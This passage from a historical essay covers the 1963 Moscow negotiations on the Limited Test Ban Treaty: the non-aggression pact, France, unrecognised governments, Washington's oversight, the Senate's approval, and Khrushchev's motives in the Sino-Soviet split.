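Harriman had called a reference to a nuclear explosion essential, but he did not get it, nor did he get the time limit. Still, a Chinese test, the case he cared about most, would clearly count as an event related to the subject matter. Gromyko had to accept a clause he had called harmful to the treaty, though it was worded to avoid accusing anyone. The final clause is probably closer to Gromyko's second draft than to any of Harriman's.

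The Americans also kept open a limited possibility of allowing peaceful explosions later. Khrushchev had told Harriman on 21 July about Soviet plans for canals and for reversing the flow of a river, and the United States was considering a new canal across Panama. The next day, Harriman cited Khrushchev's remarks and put on record that any party could propose an amendment permitting such projects. Gromyko agreed to consider one, without commitment. He also accepted that a simple majority of the parties, rather than two thirds, could pass an amendment, provided all three original parties approved. Amendment would still be harder than getting approval under the unanimous-consent rule Harriman had given up, because a majority of all the parties would also have to agree.

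### The non-aggression pact

Khrushchev argued for the non-aggression pact on 15 July by playing down the test ban. He said the nuclear powers had tested enough to go on building weapons, so a ban would end the contamination of the air without stopping the arms race. The pact, he said, would give people some moral satisfaction, even if it contained little that was specific. NATO members did not recognise East Germany and worried that signing a pact with it would amount to recognition, but Khrushchev was willing to let lawyers find wording that avoided this.

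He did not press the matter that day. In a short report quoted by the State Department, Harriman wrote that it seemed "quite clear" that Khrushchev would go ahead with the test ban without the pact. Harriman proved right, but Gromyko continued to link the two for another eight days.

On 17 July Harriman said much of the Soviet draft looked constructive and suggested two additions. One was an article on the control posts Khrushchev had proposed. The other would have ruled out interference with access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany and depended on routes through it. The Soviet draft did not define a blockade of those routes as aggression, but Harriman warned that NATO would treat it as such and "react violently". Gromyko was greatly disappointed and said the additions would bring in the whole German question and threaten the idea of a simple pact.

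Harriman wrote that night that the Soviet government might hold up the test ban to put pressure on him. On 18 July, according to the Office of the Historian's record, Gromyko demanded that the parties sign the test ban and the non-aggression pact simultaneously, and he stressed the word "simultaneously". Harriman answered that thirteen other members of NATO would have to consent to the pact and that he could not negotiate for them. He said he could only listen, report home and mention the subject in the communiqué. The next day Gromyko made his complete draft of the test ban conditional on the pact, which he called the main difficulty in the negotiations.

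Reporters in Moscow wrote that Harriman's team was proposing simultaneous declarations against aggression. Rusk told the mission to make clear that these stories were wrong, because the allies would object to any suggestion of serious negotiations on the subject.

The two sides then argued about the communiqué, a smaller problem. On 22 July Hailsham produced a paragraph about consulting the allies. Gromyko said it cast doubt on whether the pact was worth discussing. He wanted agreement that a pact was necessary.

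After that session the three principals met privately. Harriman reported in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* that Gromyko had warned that linking the pact to access to Berlin would mean "burying" it. Hailsham said that Britain would favour a pact under the right conditions, but could not say so in the communiqué. He suggested that Moscow reassure people about access in a separate statement. He and Harriman argued that a signed test ban would make the allies more willing to consider a pact, and that a delay would make them less willing.

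Gromyko gave way at another private meeting on 23 July. He first asked both envoys whether their governments were prepared to continue discussing the pact and seek an understanding, and they said yes. Harriman recorded in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23* that Gromyko replied that his government would no longer make either agreement depend on the other. Gromyko then handed over a revised paragraph for the communiqué. In the final version, published by The American Presidency Project, the three governments agreed to inform their allies and consult them about continuing the discussion.

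Khrushchev got very little for this, because a promise to consult left each NATO member free to refuse. He could have kept pressing by delaying the test ban, but that would have lost him a treaty he wanted. Harriman had given him another reason to stop by insisting that any pact guarantee Western access to Berlin, which may have looked worse to Moscow than having no pact at all.

### France and the spread of nuclear weapons

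France had no representative in Moscow, yet the Soviet draft named it. Harriman said on 15 July that it would be embarrassing to negotiate about France in its absence. Khrushchev agreed that this would be tactless and said the reference could be removed. Khrushchev would sign without France, but reserved the right to reconsider if it did not join. He would not say what he might do, because that depended partly on whether France tested underground or in the atmosphere.

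This settled the text in one afternoon but did not solve the problem. Hailsham offered to help persuade the French, though he doubted how much influence Britain had. On 22 July Gromyko said that the Soviet government might issue a formal statement about France before the treaty took effect. When Hailsham pointed out that this went beyond what Khrushchev had said, Gromyko replied that he had no text yet.

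Harriman suggested adding a sentence expressing the expectation or hope that all countries would join. Gromyko doubted that it would be useful. In Washington on 22 July, Under Secretary of State George Ball sent Kennedy a proposal to offer the French president, de Gaulle, help with nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's list of documents. Bundy warned London that mentioning the allies in the first message to de Gaulle would be "a red rag to the General". France never joined the treaty.

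Harriman made no progress on the non-diffusion agreement that the Defense Department had wanted most. Khrushchev said on the first day that he would negotiate on the basis of the known Soviet position. By 18 July Harriman had decided to play the subject down, because neither Khrushchev nor Gromyko had shown any interest. He also expected them to respond to further pressure by raising the multilateral force and American nuclear weapons in Europe. When Harriman first brought up China on 15 July, Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where it was. Harriman kept asking about China, partly because he suspected that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate it.

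### Governments that one side did not recognise

The negotiators wanted as many countries as possible to join. Two governments claimed to represent China. The Soviet Union recognised the Communist government in Peking, and the United States recognised Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan. Moscow also recognised East Germany, but Washington did not. A rule requiring all the original parties to accept each new member would exclude several of the governments that the negotiators most wanted to bind.

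The negotiators had a minor argument over the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the official text and receives documents from states that join. On 16 July Gromyko proposed the Soviet Union. Harriman preferred the United Nations, a neutral country or all three original parties together. Gromyko did not insist, and by 19 July the Soviet side had accepted three depositaries. A government could then deliver its documents to whichever of the three recognised it, which Harriman and Fisher expected to make questions of recognition easier.

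The arrangement for joining the treaty did not specify what the other two capitals had to do when they heard about a new member. On 24 July Gromyko made a statement against Chiang that caused, in Harriman's words, "so much difficulty in Washington". The next morning Harriman sent Gromyko a letter proposing how the depositaries should handle unrecognised governments. Gromyko replied in writing that afternoon, just before what Harriman had expected to be the final meeting.

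The reply alarmed Harriman because Chiang had strong supporters in the Senate. If Harriman accepted the letter, he would have to write a similar one about Communist China, and opponents could use the correspondence against the treaty. Harriman reported in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* that he asked for a private meeting and suggested that Gromyko take his letter back. Gromyko said he would if Harriman took back his own, and both did so.

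Gromyko then distinguished between two kinds of non-recognition. The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with the governments of Spain and Portugal but accepted that they existed. It did not accept that Chiang's government existed, and could not treat any document from Chiang as lawful. Harriman insisted that he was not trying to promote Chiang but wanted the treaty to bind everyone. The United States was prepared to see East Germany join without recognising it.

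Hailsham, who had learned of Harriman's letter only after its delivery, was angry that nobody had consulted him. He still tried to help, suggesting that an unrecognised government might declare itself bound without becoming a party or getting a vote on amendments. Gromyko thought this was too close to the American proposal.

Gromyko offered an oral understanding in its place. If Chiang sent his documents to Moscow, the Soviet government would refuse them. If Washington accepted them, Moscow would consider this unlawful but make no further statement. The United States could do the same if, for example, Moscow accepted East Germany. Harriman asked whether he could describe the understanding without naming anyone. Gromyko said he could write "x", although they both knew who "x" was.

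It was a risky way to settle the matter, given the trouble Dean's oral remarks had caused the previous autumn. But Gromyko repeated his position several times, and Harriman told him what he intended to say to the Senate. They also left out only what neither government could risk putting in writing.

For Washington's benefit, Harriman also made the point that the treaty would not limit the use of nuclear weapons in self-defence. Gromyko "looked baffled" and said that the treaty was about tests.

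| Issue | Opening positions | Settlement | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground tests | West: ban with inspection. Soviet Union: ban without it | Three-environment ban, no inspection | 1 (15 July) |
| France | Soviet draft named it; the West objected | No mention; Soviet position reserved | 1 for the text (15 July) |
| Non-diffusion | US wanted talks; Soviet side showed little interest | Harriman played it down | 4 (15–18 July) |
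| Depositary | Soviet Union alone, or the UN, a neutral or all three | All three | 4 (16–19 July) |
| Peaceful uses | West: permit under conditions. Soviet Union: no clause | Clause dropped; amendment possible | 7 (16–22 July) |
| Withdrawal | West: essential. Soviet Union: no clause | Right to leave after three months' notice | 7 (16–22 July) |
| Non-aggression pact | Soviet Union: sign with the test ban. West: no authority | Link dropped; allies to be consulted | 9 (15–23 July) |
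| Unrecognised governments | US: written procedure. Soviet Union: nothing that legitimised Chiang | Oral understanding | 2 (24–25 July) |

### The initialling and a British verdict

After more than an hour and a half of private discussion on 25 July, Harriman told the full meeting that he needed authority from Washington to accept the oral understanding. He suggested meeting again the next day. Kaysen thought it would be quicker to telephone the White House from Spiridonovka Palace, where they were meeting. He had already raised this with Kohler, the American ambassador, and a Soviet official had agreed to arrange the call.

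Harriman left with Kaysen and Akalovsky at 7 pm and sent for Hailsham in case Washington wanted a witness. According to *Harriman's Personal Notes on Meeting with Gromyko, July 25*, the three principal Western negotiators present first agreed on the wording of the understanding. Kaysen then tried to call Bundy, but a New York operator told him there was no such person. On his second attempt, he asked for the White House switchboard and learned that Bundy was in the Situation Room with Kennedy, who was on another line to Macmillan.

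Kaysen read the understanding to Bundy twice. The line was poor, and the State Department's *Telephone Conversation between Bundy and Kaysen, July 25* has "garble" in place of many of Kaysen's answers. Bundy repeated the terms and checked that accepting a government's accession would not mean recognising that government. He consulted Kennedy and gave permission to go ahead. Harriman returned to the meeting and asked Gromyko where the copies for initialling were.

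Kohler reported in *Telegram 347 from Moscow, July 26* that the treaty texts were distributed at 7.15, so the White House had cleared the last obstacle in about a quarter of an hour. Photographers rushed in, but reporters had to hold the text until 10 pm. When they kept asking why the meeting had lasted so long, Gromyko said the result was what mattered.

Three days later Duncan Wilson of the British team told his American friend Barnett what he thought of the negotiators. Barnett wrote that Wilson considered Hailsham "elephantine" and thought his delegation had spent its efforts making up for his amateurism. The cables give a somewhat more favorable picture of Hailsham. His question on 19 July drew out Gromyko's actual objection, and he helped find language on several other points.

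Wilson called Harriman the great man of the meeting. He admired Harriman's command of the discussions and thought his restraint concealed a capacity for toughness and even anger, some of which Gromyko had seen on the 19th. Wilson may have been generous because he was talking to an American, but he also said that Gromyko had given the most "professional" performance.

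## Control from Washington and approval by the Senate

Kennedy supervised the Moscow talks closely. He and a few advisers read Harriman's cables, argued over single phrases in the treaty and could send new instructions in time for the next day's session. They could respond quickly because his advisers also wrote and approved the replies. But Kennedy had kept the Joint Chiefs at a distance and told the French and West Germans little, so he had to deal with all of them once there was a text.

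### Answers within a day

Moscow was seven hours ahead of Washington, so Harriman could report on an afternoon session while American officials were still at work and have a reply by the next morning. On 18 July Gromyko read out his first withdrawal clause at a session that began at 4.30 pm, and Kennedy discussed withdrawal with his advisers the same day. When the negotiators met again at 3 pm on the 19th, Harriman told Gromyko he had received a "prompt reply from Washington", according to the State Department.

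Rusk, Ball, Thompson, Foster, Bundy and Smith met with Kennedy on 18, 23 and 24 July, and the JFK Library's *Meetings* (1963) lists all of them except Bundy for the 22nd. They could agree on an order in a meeting and issue it without circulating it to the departments. For example, Rusk drafted one of the most important telegrams himself, and Foster, Thompson, Ball and Bundy cleared it.

This group was often less eager than Harriman. According to Smith, before Kennedy arrived on the 18th, someone remarked that the Moscow delegation had "pact fever" and needed slowing down. Bundy told Kennedy that everyone present thought the Soviet government wanted a treaty and would accept American terms if the United States waited. Ball doubted that the Senate would approve Gromyko's clause, because a party could use it to leave the treaty for reasons unrelated to testing. He added that the Soviet government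 had justified its 1961 tests in much the same terms. Washington therefore instructed Harriman to ask for more. Without these instructions, he might have settled for Gromyko's first version.

Kennedy overruled Harriman again on 23 July. Harriman thought he should accept the Soviet wording on the non-aggression pact in the communiqué, since Gromyko had stopped making the test ban depend on a pact. Kennedy told him to insist on language that did not commit the United States to achieving one. Kennedy had also forbidden Harriman to agree to a summit without asking him first.

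Washington gave way on other points. According to the State Department, officials at a meeting on 21 July agreed with McCone, the CIA director, that the treaty should not mention underground tests. The next day Harriman and Gromyko worked out a sentence about a future ban that would include underground tests, and the sentence stayed in the final text.

None of this lengthened the talks much, because the negotiators usually had something else to discuss while they waited. They were still arguing about the non-aggression pact the day after they settled the withdrawal clause.

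### "Or any other nuclear explosion"

On 23 July, six days after the drafters added these words to Article I, Kennedy's advisers began to worry that the article might seem to forbid using nuclear weapons in war. The treaty's title referred only to tests, but Ball thought some Americans, and possibly some Germans, would read the article that way.

Rusk and Sorensen considered this too far-fetched to raise with the Russians. Ball and the others wanted to deal with it somehow, and the group discussed revising the article or adding a protocol. They instead drafted a telegram that asked Harriman to explain the American view to Gromyko. According to the State Department, Kennedy read the draft after the meeting and asked for one more sentence allowing Harriman to say nothing if raising the subject would seriously complicate his task.

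Harriman said nothing, and reported on 24 July that his team had noticed the problem before recommending the text but had found no wording that would avoid it. Fisher, McNaughton and a British legal expert agreed that the article did not legally apply to the use of weapons in hostilities.

By then Washington was more worried, mainly about the Senate. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, told Rusk that the phrase would give opponents talking points and almost certainly lead the Senate to attach a reservation. Rusk replied that he had gone over the treaty with three Senate committees and nobody had brought it up.

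McNamara is not on the attendance list for that day's White House meeting, but the minutes record his view that two more days of negotiation would be worthwhile if they produced clearer wording. Ball thought it was too late to ask for a change and preferred an exchange of notes or a statement in the communiqué. Rusk suggested offering the Soviets a sentence for the communiqué saying that the treaty did not limit the use of nuclear weapons in self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. The Americans would drop the sentence if the Soviets objected. Kennedy agreed.

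Then Kaysen telephoned from Moscow. According to the State Department's record, he said that the delegation felt "the cure was worse than the disease" and that the British had joined in the decision not to raise the point. The delegation presumably feared that asking would suggest the text was open to doubt. An unhelpful answer from Gromyko would have left the Americans worse off than if they had never asked.

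Kennedy dropped the idea of using the communiqué, but he wanted Rusk to be able to tell senators that the negotiators had discussed the point with the Russians. He thought an oral exchange would be enough, although Ball did not. In telegram 320, as published by the U.S. Department of State, Rusk told Harriman to inform Gromyko, in a "casual, informative fashion", that if anyone asked, Washington would reply that the treaty did not affect the right of self-defence. If Gromyko disagreed, Harriman was to hold up the proceedings until they had resolved the matter.

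Harriman raised the mistaken reading of the treaty on 25 July, during his private talk with Gromyko about Chiang. He recalled Khrushchev's remark that a test ban was not disarmament, and said the misreading came from people who might be for or against the treaty. Gromyko, puzzled, answered that the treaty dealt with tests, which gave Kennedy the record he wanted. According to the State Department, Bundy asked Kaysen by telephone that evening whether he had done anything about "320", and Kaysen said there was no problem.

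Kennedy's solution took a few minutes instead of McNamara's two days. It also proved useful, because the worry was less far-fetched than Rusk and Sorensen had thought. Eisenhower raised it with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in August, and Kennedy had to assure senators about it in writing in September.

### De Gaulle and Bonn

Kennedy wanted his letter to de Gaulle to arrive shortly before the announcement of the initialling. In it he offered to explore "alternatives" that might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary, by which he meant American nuclear assistance. Charles Bohlen, now ambassador in Paris, complained about the "fuzziness" of the offer. He worried that the French would use it against Washington if the real terms proved narrow. Kennedy and his advisers decided to keep the offer vague.

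McCone thought ordinary diplomacy with France was unproductive and urged Rusk to reach de Gaulle through Gaston Palewski, the French atomic energy minister, before a press conference on 29 July. Otherwise, he said, de Gaulle would probably take a position he could not abandon without great embarrassment, and the test ban would go "out the window". Rusk was unresponsive, and Ball was not inclined to offer concessions.

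McCone was right about the press conference, where de Gaulle rejected the treaty, but wrong about the consequences. According to Burr and Montford, de Gaulle replied to Kennedy that France could not accept help with conditions on the use of its weapons, because such conditions were incompatible with sovereignty. An earlier letter would probably have received the same reply. Kennedy did take one useful precaution on 23 July, when Washington told Harriman to urge the Soviet side not to comment if de Gaulle refused to sign, and to warn that the United States would otherwise have to make a similar statement about China.

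The West German government feared that East Germany would gain recognition by joining the treaty. On 24 July, the day before the initialling, Rusk instructed the ambassador in Bonn to tell Gerhard Schröder, the foreign minister, that governments could sign the same multilateral agreement without recognising each other. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, complained bitterly to McNamara soon afterwards that nobody had consulted Bonn. McNamara denied that the treaty implied recognition and added that it would leave the United States with an atomic technology the Soviets could never obtain.

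Kennedy could have avoided some of this resentment by having Rusk give his reassurance weeks earlier. It rested on general diplomatic practice, so it would have revealed nothing about the talks.

### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

Kennedy had kept the Joint Chiefs from taking a formal position before the talks. In a recording of 9 July, quoted in the JFK Library's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording on Nuclear Test Ban* (2007), he told Taylor and McNamara that he could accept the Chiefs' separate criticisms, but that a joint finding against even an atmospheric ban would leak while Harriman was in Moscow. He was willing to let them testify freely once he had presented his own case.

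The Chiefs sent McNamara a joint opinion anyway, the day after the talks opened. In the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they judged a three-environment ban militarily disadvantageous. The United States would lose the chance to test very large weapons, of 10 to 100 megatons, and to study how nuclear explosions affected missile silos and missile defences. The Soviet Union probably already knew more about these subjects, and might conduct some tests undetected. The Chiefs conceded that this ban was less objectionable than a comprehensive one, but thought only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it.

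On 18 July Kennedy asked for a list of the ban's military disadvantages so that he could prepare his answers. He and his advisers did not approve a suggestion to call the Chiefs into a meeting of the Committee of Principals. Three days later McNamara proposed a White Paper on whether the ban was in the national interest. McCone objected that the government had already decided that question. He warned that if the paper leaked, critics would say officials were only now finding out whether a policy they had long endorsed was good. McNamara withdrew the proposal, and the group agreed instead to prepare a paper arguing for the treaty.

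After the initialling, the Chiefs had to judge an actual treaty. In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27* (1963), Taylor asked, among other questions, whether it would widen the split in the Communist bloc and why the Russians wanted it now after rejecting similar proposals. In the Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, the Chiefs largely repeated their July account of the weapons the United States could not test. But they now thought that dividing the Soviet Union further from China and restraining the spread of nuclear weapons would outweigh those losses. They also called the likely gains from Soviet cheating relatively minor, provided the United States kept up adequate safeguards. They most feared "euphoria" in the West, which might weaken the willingness to spend on defence.

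Waiting had helped Kennedy, because by August the Chiefs could oppose the treaty only by asking the Senate to reject something the government had already signed. It was easier to ask for something in return, and they named four safeguards. Kaysen later called what they had asked for a "high price". Kennedy repeated all four safeguards in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963).

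| Joint Chiefs' safeguard, 12 August | Kennedy's assurance, 10 September |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive and aggressive underground testing | Underground tests "vigorously and diligently carried forward", with the necessary funds |
| Modern laboratories that attract and keep scientists | Strong laboratories and a vigorous weapons programme |
| Ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Readiness to resume, at once if Soviet tests violate the treaty |
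| Better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity | Expanded and improved detection facilities |

### Winning over the Senate

Kennedy brought in senators much earlier than he did the Chiefs. On 18 July he agreed to see John Pastore and telephone Clinton Anderson, hoping to stop them from opposing the treaty before the talks finished. In Moscow the same day, according to the Office of the Historian, Harriman told Gromyko that Kennedy's public statements on such matters were addressed mainly to the Senate, where the president needed 67 votes.

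McCone sounded out several senators on 21 and 22 July. Anderson supported the treaty and said that Henry Jackson, Stuart Symington and Richard Russell would too. But at dinner that evening Jackson refused to commit himself. He was furious with McNamara over the TFX, a disputed contract for a fighter aircraft, and McCone thought this alone might turn him against the treaty. Pastore gave tentative support, partly because he hoped the treaty would create a "moral inhibition" against Chinese testing. Russell eventually opposed the treaty, despite Anderson's prediction.

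On 23 July, two days before the treaty was initialled, Rusk came to the White House from a session with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He thought there was a good chance that every member except Frank Lausche would vote for the treaty. Kennedy and his advisers were also choosing senators to attend the signing in Moscow. Kennedy wanted to send none unless both William Fulbright, the committee's Democratic chairman, and Bourke Hickenlooper, its senior Republican, agreed to go. He also sought the support of former presidents. On the 24th he left a meeting to go over the treaty with Harry Truman by telephone, and that day he and Rusk discussed Eisenhower's position, according to the JFK Library's *Telephone Recordings* (1963).

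Rusk noticed that several senators felt let down, because they had been preparing to fight a comprehensive ban and many of their arguments did not apply to this one. They could no longer complain that three or seven inspections were too few, since a three-environment ban needed none. They also could not argue that the Soviet Union would gain by testing secretly underground while American laboratories lost their scientists, because both countries could test there openly. Kennedy likewise wrote in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) of 8 August that the treaty prohibited only tests "that we ourselves can police".

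In that message Kennedy also assured senators that the treaty was the whole agreement and was not conditional on any other understanding. He did not mention the oral understanding about unrecognised governments that Harriman had obtained before initialling the treaty. Kennedy could argue that this understanding added no obligation to the treaty, and he dealt with recognition separately in the message, but his assurance was more favourable than the events of 25 July warranted.

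*Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) found that 47 percent of Americans approved of a test ban without qualification and 26 percent approved on conditions, such as inspection or the Soviet Union keeping its word. Another 17 percent were opposed, nearly all because they expected the Soviet Union to break the agreement. The poll appeared a week before the talks, so it measured support for a test ban in general. The final treaty may have suited the doubters better, since the United States could detect most violations for itself. But in late July Murrow found the public confused and urged Kennedy to speak without waiting for Harriman's return. Kennedy addressed the country on television on 26 July.

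The Senate began its debate on 9 September. That day the Preparedness Subcommittee, led by John Stennis, issued a report, approved by six votes to one, that warned of "serious and perhaps formidable military disadvantages", according to The Press' *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963). But Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, who had warned of "virtual surrender" in June, announced he would vote for the treaty. He and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, had also asked Kennedy for the letter of assurances.

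Besides the Chiefs' four safeguards, Kennedy promised in the letter that the treaty would not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons in defence of the United States and its allies. He also promised to act if anyone used Cuba to get round the treaty, to go on refusing to recognise East Germany, and to continue work on peaceful nuclear explosives. McCone had warned in July that banning peaceful explosions would almost certainly turn the Atomic Energy Commission against the treaty.

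The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, with 66 needed. A majority of Republicans voted in favour, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009).

### Testing moves underground

Kennedy had told the Senate that the treaty would "radically limit" the testing both countries would otherwise do. The treaty ended their atmospheric tests, but underground testing increased, as EBSCO notes, and continued for three decades. The United States was already testing underground and would surely have continued, but Kennedy's promise of a vigorous testing programme would have made it politically damaging for him or a successor to slow down.

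The safeguards may also have damaged Moscow's trust. According to the August memorandum in General Taylor's papers, the Soviet government must have seen them as "a low blow" if Thompson really had offered Dobrynin restraint on underground tests (Office of the Historian).

The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests formally lasted longest, although the United States never resumed them. Burr and Montford report that the country maintained ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff for this purpose until Congress ended the programme in 1993. They put the total cost at between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

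Some underground explosions leaked radioactive debris, a problem Gromyko and the envoys had spent so long trying to cover in Article I. A National Security Archive briefing, reposted in Beyond Nuclear's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty 50 Years Later*, cites a State Department document describing a tacit "gentleman's agreement" between the two governments not to publicise these leaks. Washington especially wanted to avoid public criticism of testing in general.

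That criticism weakened once the most visible tests stopped. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, argue that the treaty unexpectedly reduced the pressure on governments to ban the remaining tests because it removed most of the fallout. Negotiators did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

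## How much of the speed came from the leaders' channel

The eleven days of talks in Moscow produced a smaller treaty than the comprehensive one negotiators had pursued for almost five years in Geneva, so comparing the two periods does not show how much time the leaders saved. Harriman gave up on the comprehensive treaty in one afternoon, and negotiators did not finish writing one until 1996. Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan did speed up the smaller treaty, but probably by months rather than years. Khrushchev also had reasons for wanting it that summer that had little to do with Kennedy.

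### Four ways to count

| Starting point | Time to the initialling on 25 July 1963 | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|
| Talks open in Moscow, 15 July 1963 | 11 days, including the first and the last | Final drafting, and bargaining over the points still open |
| Kennedy's speech, 10 June 1963 | 45 days | Preparation and negotiation after the talks became public |
| Western three-environment draft, 27 August 1962 | 332 days | The wait for Khrushchev to accept this kind of treaty, plus the final drafting |
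| Geneva conference opens, 31 October 1958 | 1,728 days, almost five years | The whole effort, most of it spent on a comprehensive ban |

Counting only the eleven days of talks leaves out the writing of the Western draft and what the governments had learned in Geneva about where they could not agree. ADST also attributes the shortness of the talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberations. But counting from 1958 includes too much, because the final treaty did not need the years of argument about control posts and earthquakes.

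Khrushchev made his offer in East Berlin 22 days after the speech. Harriman met him 13 days later, and the talks took up the remaining 10 of the 45 days.

I find no better guide than the 332 days between the draft and the treaty, because the final treaty was recognisably the original draft. After 309 days, Khrushchev said publicly in East Berlin that he would accept a three-environment ban. The governments then needed only 23 more. So explaining why he changed his mind matters more than explaining why the negotiators finished so fast.

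The count can also start on 15 April, when Kennedy and Macmillan offered to send envoys, which gives 101 days. This may be the fairest measure of the leaders' channel, since it includes the nine days their ambassadors spent trying to deliver the letter.

### An old draft and a narrower treaty

Much of the speed in Moscow came from having an existing draft. If the teams had started without one, every article might have taken a week, as the withdrawal clause did.

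The narrower scope probably saved more time than the draft did, because it removed the dispute over inspection. Negotiators had to settle that dispute for the comprehensive treaty of 1996, which provides for on-site inspection and a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring facilities. The formal talks for that treaty lasted more than two and a half years, even though the Cold War was already over.

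But neither the draft nor the scope can explain why the treaty came in 1963, because Khrushchev could have had roughly the same one a year earlier. Burr and Montford point out that the United States had raised a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and that he rejected one out of hand until the late spring of 1963.

### The Cuban crisis and the test series

Short histories of the Cold War often present the treaty as a result of the Cuban missile crisis, which is partly right. Both leaders wrote about disarmament in the letters that ended the crisis, and Burr and Montford think the dangers of the crisis made both sides more interested in a test ban.

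The missile crisis helps to explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement of some kind, but much less why Khrushchev chose a partial ban in July 1963. He agreed to remove his missiles on 28 October 1962 and offered the partial ban 247 days later. In between, he tried for a comprehensive ban, quarrelled with Kennedy over the number of inspections and let the talks collapse.

Both countries had also tested heavily in 1961 and 1962. Burr and Montford put the total at more than 200 weapons. Laboratories in both countries had new data to work through, so giving up atmospheric tests was a smaller sacrifice in 1963 than it would have been in 1961. This also made a treaty easier to reach, but it did not determine the timing.

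### What the leaders added

The case for personal diplomacy starts with Khrushchev's own rejection of the partial ban in his letters to Kennedy, which no delegate in Geneva could reverse. Burr and Montford credit the secret messages, and then the American University speech, with getting negotiations moving. The letters also gave Khrushchev a date to prepare for and an envoy he knew. In Moscow, Harriman and Gromyko could get decisions from their governments within a day.

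But Khrushchev conceded nothing about testing in the spring letters. His letter of December 1962, in which he accepted an inspection quota that Dean denied offering, had also set the talks back by about half a year. The net gain from the leaders' channel looks modest once that delay is subtracted from whatever time the later letters saved.

The effect of Kennedy's speech is harder to judge. Around four days after it, Khrushchev told Spaak that a partial ban might be possible, so the speech may have influenced him. But a long letter from the Chinese Communist Party, dated 14 June of the same week, attacked the Soviet leadership's whole approach to the West, and that may have influenced him too.

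### Khrushchev's quarrel with China

By 1963 the Soviet and Chinese parties were openly disputing who should lead the world's communists. Khrushchev had withdrawn Soviet specialists from China in 1960, and Chinese leaders had called his retreat over Cuba a new "Munich". Time's *The Spirit of Moscow*, published that summer, reported that Western diplomats considered the quarrel Khrushchev's main reason for wanting a test ban, ahead of the cost of testing.

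Harriman came to a similar view during the talks. On 18 July he cabled Washington that he was beginning to piece together a theory of why Khrushchev was interested in a ban then. In this theory, since the Chinese would not join, Khrushchev would get as many other countries as possible to sign, leaving China as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". That would hurt the Chinese among the poorer countries, where the Soviet and Chinese parties were competing for support. The theory would also explain why Khrushchev cared so much about France.

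Harriman had some evidence for this. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had told him the year before that world opinion would force China to join a test ban. When Harriman now said he doubted it, Zhukov replied that "all 130 countries" should sign, and that pressure from the underdeveloped ones, particularly in Africa, would then be extremely strong. Even so, Harriman called his own theory "too nebulous" to accept or to let affect his tactics.

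The other well-known piece of evidence is a remark by Gromyko's wife to Kohler, the American ambassador, at a reception in the Polish embassy on 22 July. She told him that Harriman must do everything necessary to get the treaty. When the Chinese exploded their first bomb, she said, "we will have a basis on which to call them to account". The State Department prints her remark in a note to the minutes of 24 July, and the cable reporting it reached Kennedy.

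There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on her remark. She was talking to the American ambassador three days before the initialling, and urging Harriman to settle was useful to her husband. She also gave a different motive from the one in Harriman's cable. He thought Khrushchev wanted to embarrass China in front of other countries, whereas she was worried about the Chinese bomb.

Khrushchev denied that he was at all worried about a Chinese bomb. American intelligence officers reviewed his statements in September 1963 in a report to the secretary of state, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963). Khrushchev had said that exploding one bomb was very different from producing nuclear weapons, and that only the United States and the Soviet Union had the economic strength to accumulate them. Hughes thought the Soviet leaders might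 dread a Chinese arsenal and be hiding their fear. But he was more confident that they were using the treaty to isolate China politically, since it did nothing to slow the Chinese programme and, in his words, only "casts some onus" on the government pursuing it.

Chinese scholarship gives Khrushchev's denial some support. Cui and Wang (2025), in *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs*, find that Soviet leaders turned down China's early requests for help on the grounds that it lacked the economic and scientific capacity to build such weapons. Soviet leaders began helping with a bomb in 1957 but, by Cui and Wang's account, had not changed their opinion of China's prospects. If Khrushchev still held that opinion in 1963, he may have meant at least part of what he told the Americans.

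Khrushchev's later behaviour suggests that he did fear China. In October 1963 he was ready to drop Soviet objections to NATO's planned nuclear fleet in return for an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons. Selvage, in *The Warsaw Pact and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1963-1965*, concludes from East European archives that Khrushchev wanted this agreement to press China to abandon its bomb. In January 1964 he told Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, that Chinese forces were massing on the Soviet border and that he would order a nuclear strike if they crossed it. He may have become more afraid after the treaty, or been unwilling to admit any fear to Harriman.

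Historians with access to the archives agree fairly well on the political motive. The fullest account is Lorenz Lüthi's *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), which Xia, Mastny and colleagues (2008) discuss at length in *Roundtable IX-25*. Lüthi concludes that Khrushchev chose a nuclear agreement with the United States over reconciliation with the Chinese. Mao had already decided on a break and wanted Khrushchev to take the blame. Sergey Radchenko, one of the reviewers, disagrees with Lüthi about the causes of the split but agrees on this point. He has "no doubt" that at some point in 1963 Khrushchev decided the split was inevitable and turned to the West to boost his credentials. Radchenko adds that the choice was a setback for conservatives in Khrushchev's own party.

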